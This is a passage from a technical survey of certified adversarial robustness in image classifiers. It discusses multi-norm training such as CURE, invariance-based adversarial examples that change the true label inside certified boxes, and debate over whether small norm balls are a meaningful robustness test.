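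At 8/255, the certified accuracy of 35.49% is almost the same as the 35.42% that the ℓ∞-distance networks described earlier reached in 2021. The older result required a special type of neuron, whereas CNN-7 is a conventional network whose verifier needs much more computation.

### Certificates in several norms

Training for one norm doesn't necessarily help with another. Jiang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A network trained for ℓ∞ had a certified ℓ2 accuracy of 6.0%, and a network trained for ℓ2 had a certified ℓ∞ accuracy of 0%.

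The geometry makes this plausible, since neither region contains the other. The ball allows a single entry to change about 16 times as much as the box does, but the box's corners lie far outside the ball. However, certified accuracy can be low even when a model is robust, because loose bounds can also make a proof fail.

Jiang and colleagues therefore aim for robustness over the union of the regions, which means a network has to be robust to every change allowed by any of the norms. The certified accuracies for each norm don't determine the certified accuracy for the union. Suppose the verifier certifies 30% of images in ℓ∞ and 50% in ℓ2. The union accuracy is 30% if every image certified in ℓ∞ is also certified in ℓ2, and zero if no image is certified in both.

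The CURE framework extends the small-box idea to ℓ2. It finds an adversarial input in a slightly reduced ℓ2 ball and propagates a small ℓ∞ box around it to compute the ℓ2 loss. Each training step combines this loss with the ℓ∞ loss by taking a weighted sum, taking the larger of the two, or using one norm for half of the images and the other for the rest. Another loss term, called bound alignment, encourages the output bounds for the two norms to have similar distributions on images already certified in one of them. CURE can also fine-tune existing networks, which is faster than training from scratch.

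CURE's main results are 32.0% for handwritten digits, 25.8% for CIFAR-10 and 10.6% for TinyImageNet, across several radii. The paper describes these numbers inconsistently, as the union accuracies CURE reaches in the abstract and as maximum improvements over earlier training in the list of contributions. Under either reading, CURE improves on training for a single norm.

### When the right answer changes inside the box

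A robustness proof shows that the network gives the same answer throughout the region. This is desirable only if that answer is right throughout the region, which no verifier checks. The specification applies one label from the dataset to every point in the region.

The assumption that every image in a box belongs to the same class must fail at large radii, because boxes around images of different classes overlap. At a radius of 0.5, for example, every box contains the same uniformly grey picture. The assumption can also fail at much smaller radii. Suppose two images of handwritten digits differ only by a faint stroke of brightness 0.25. At a radius of 0.3, the box around the image with the stroke also contains the other image. If people read the two images as different digits, a network proved robust on that box must misclassify one of them.

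In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered the class people see but not the network's answer. They call the results invariance-based adversarial examples, whereas ordinary adversarial examples change the network's answer but not the class people see. Human labellers judged whether the class had changed, and the attack succeeded against leading networks, both those trained against attacks and those with certified robustness. The changes were within the radius for which the certified networks were provably robust, so the certificates were mathematically correct but guaranteed that the network would keep its original answer when the correct answer had changed.

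Tramèr and colleagues also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks less accurate on invariance-based ones, so retraining with a larger radius would tend to make the problem worse.

They trace the existence of such classifiers to features in standard datasets that predict the label too robustly. In an extreme example, every picture of a 7 in a dataset has one white corner pixel, and that pixel is black in every other picture. A classifier that uses only that pixel would be perfectly accurate on the dataset. It would also be provably robust at every ℓ∞ radius below 0.5, because a change that small could not move the pixel past mid-grey. But it would still output "7" if someone changed the shape of a 7 within the allowed radius. Neither test accuracy nor certified accuracy would reveal this fault, since both use labels from the same dataset.

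Whether labels stay valid under perturbation also affects robust accuracy on photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) studies how far robustness can go and includes a human evaluation. If people would label some altered images differently, 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target. For instance, if 5% of the boxes around test images contain an image that clearly belongs to another class, a classifier that always agrees with people can be robust on at most 95% of the test images.

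### Is a small ball the right test?

Label changes are one part of the broader criticism that pixel distances match human vision poorly. Two images can be close in ℓ∞ and look different, like the digits with and without the faint stroke. Images can also look almost the same and be far apart. Shifting the bright stripe from the previous section by one pixel gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1, the largest possible.

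A smaller radius makes label changes less likely but excludes more harmless changes, so no choice of radius fixes both problems. Switching to ℓ2 or ℓ1 changes which images are close, but the distance still doesn't match how similar images look to people. For example, moving the stripe produces an ℓ2 distance of 1.41, far more than the usual radius of 0.5.

Supporters of norm balls can argue that robustness within a small ball is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness in general. If the radius is so small that no perturbation within it would change the label a person gives, every counterexample is a real error. A network that fails the test is not robust in any broad sense, even though the test doesn't cover rotation, fog or dirt. This argument is strong at a radius of 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. It is weaker for digits at 0.3, where a perturbation can erase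 a faint stroke. It also doesn't justify treating higher certified accuracy as evidence of safety in general.

A practical argument for using balls is that tools built for them are useful elsewhere. König argues that most verification tasks can be translated into local robustness queries, and mentions a 2022 competition benchmark that reduces a bias field, a smooth distortion of brightness, to an ordinary ℓ∞ problem. The translation still has to describe the right set of images, but the verifier needs no changes.

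There is also some evidence that training for norm balls helps with other changes. Jiang and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on geometric changes, such as rotation and scaling, and on patches, although the training included neither. They report figures of 6.8% for geometric changes and 16.0% for patches, but it is again unclear whether these are accuracies or improvements. They see the results as confirmation that robustness to norm-bounded changes is the basis for robustness to other kinds. Even if the figures are improvements, which is the more favourable reading, most images would probably remain uncertified against geometric changes.

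Recent benchmarks suggest that verification researchers take both sides of the argument seriously. Most of the image problems that Ladner and colleagues describe in 2026 still use ℓ∞ radii, but the sentence benchmark described earlier uses fitted boxes instead. According to the description of the slanted-digit benchmark, real-world shifts are less studied than norm-bounded changes but are of practical interest. A third benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, predicts the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings. Between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%, which an engineer can compare directly with a sensor's known error.
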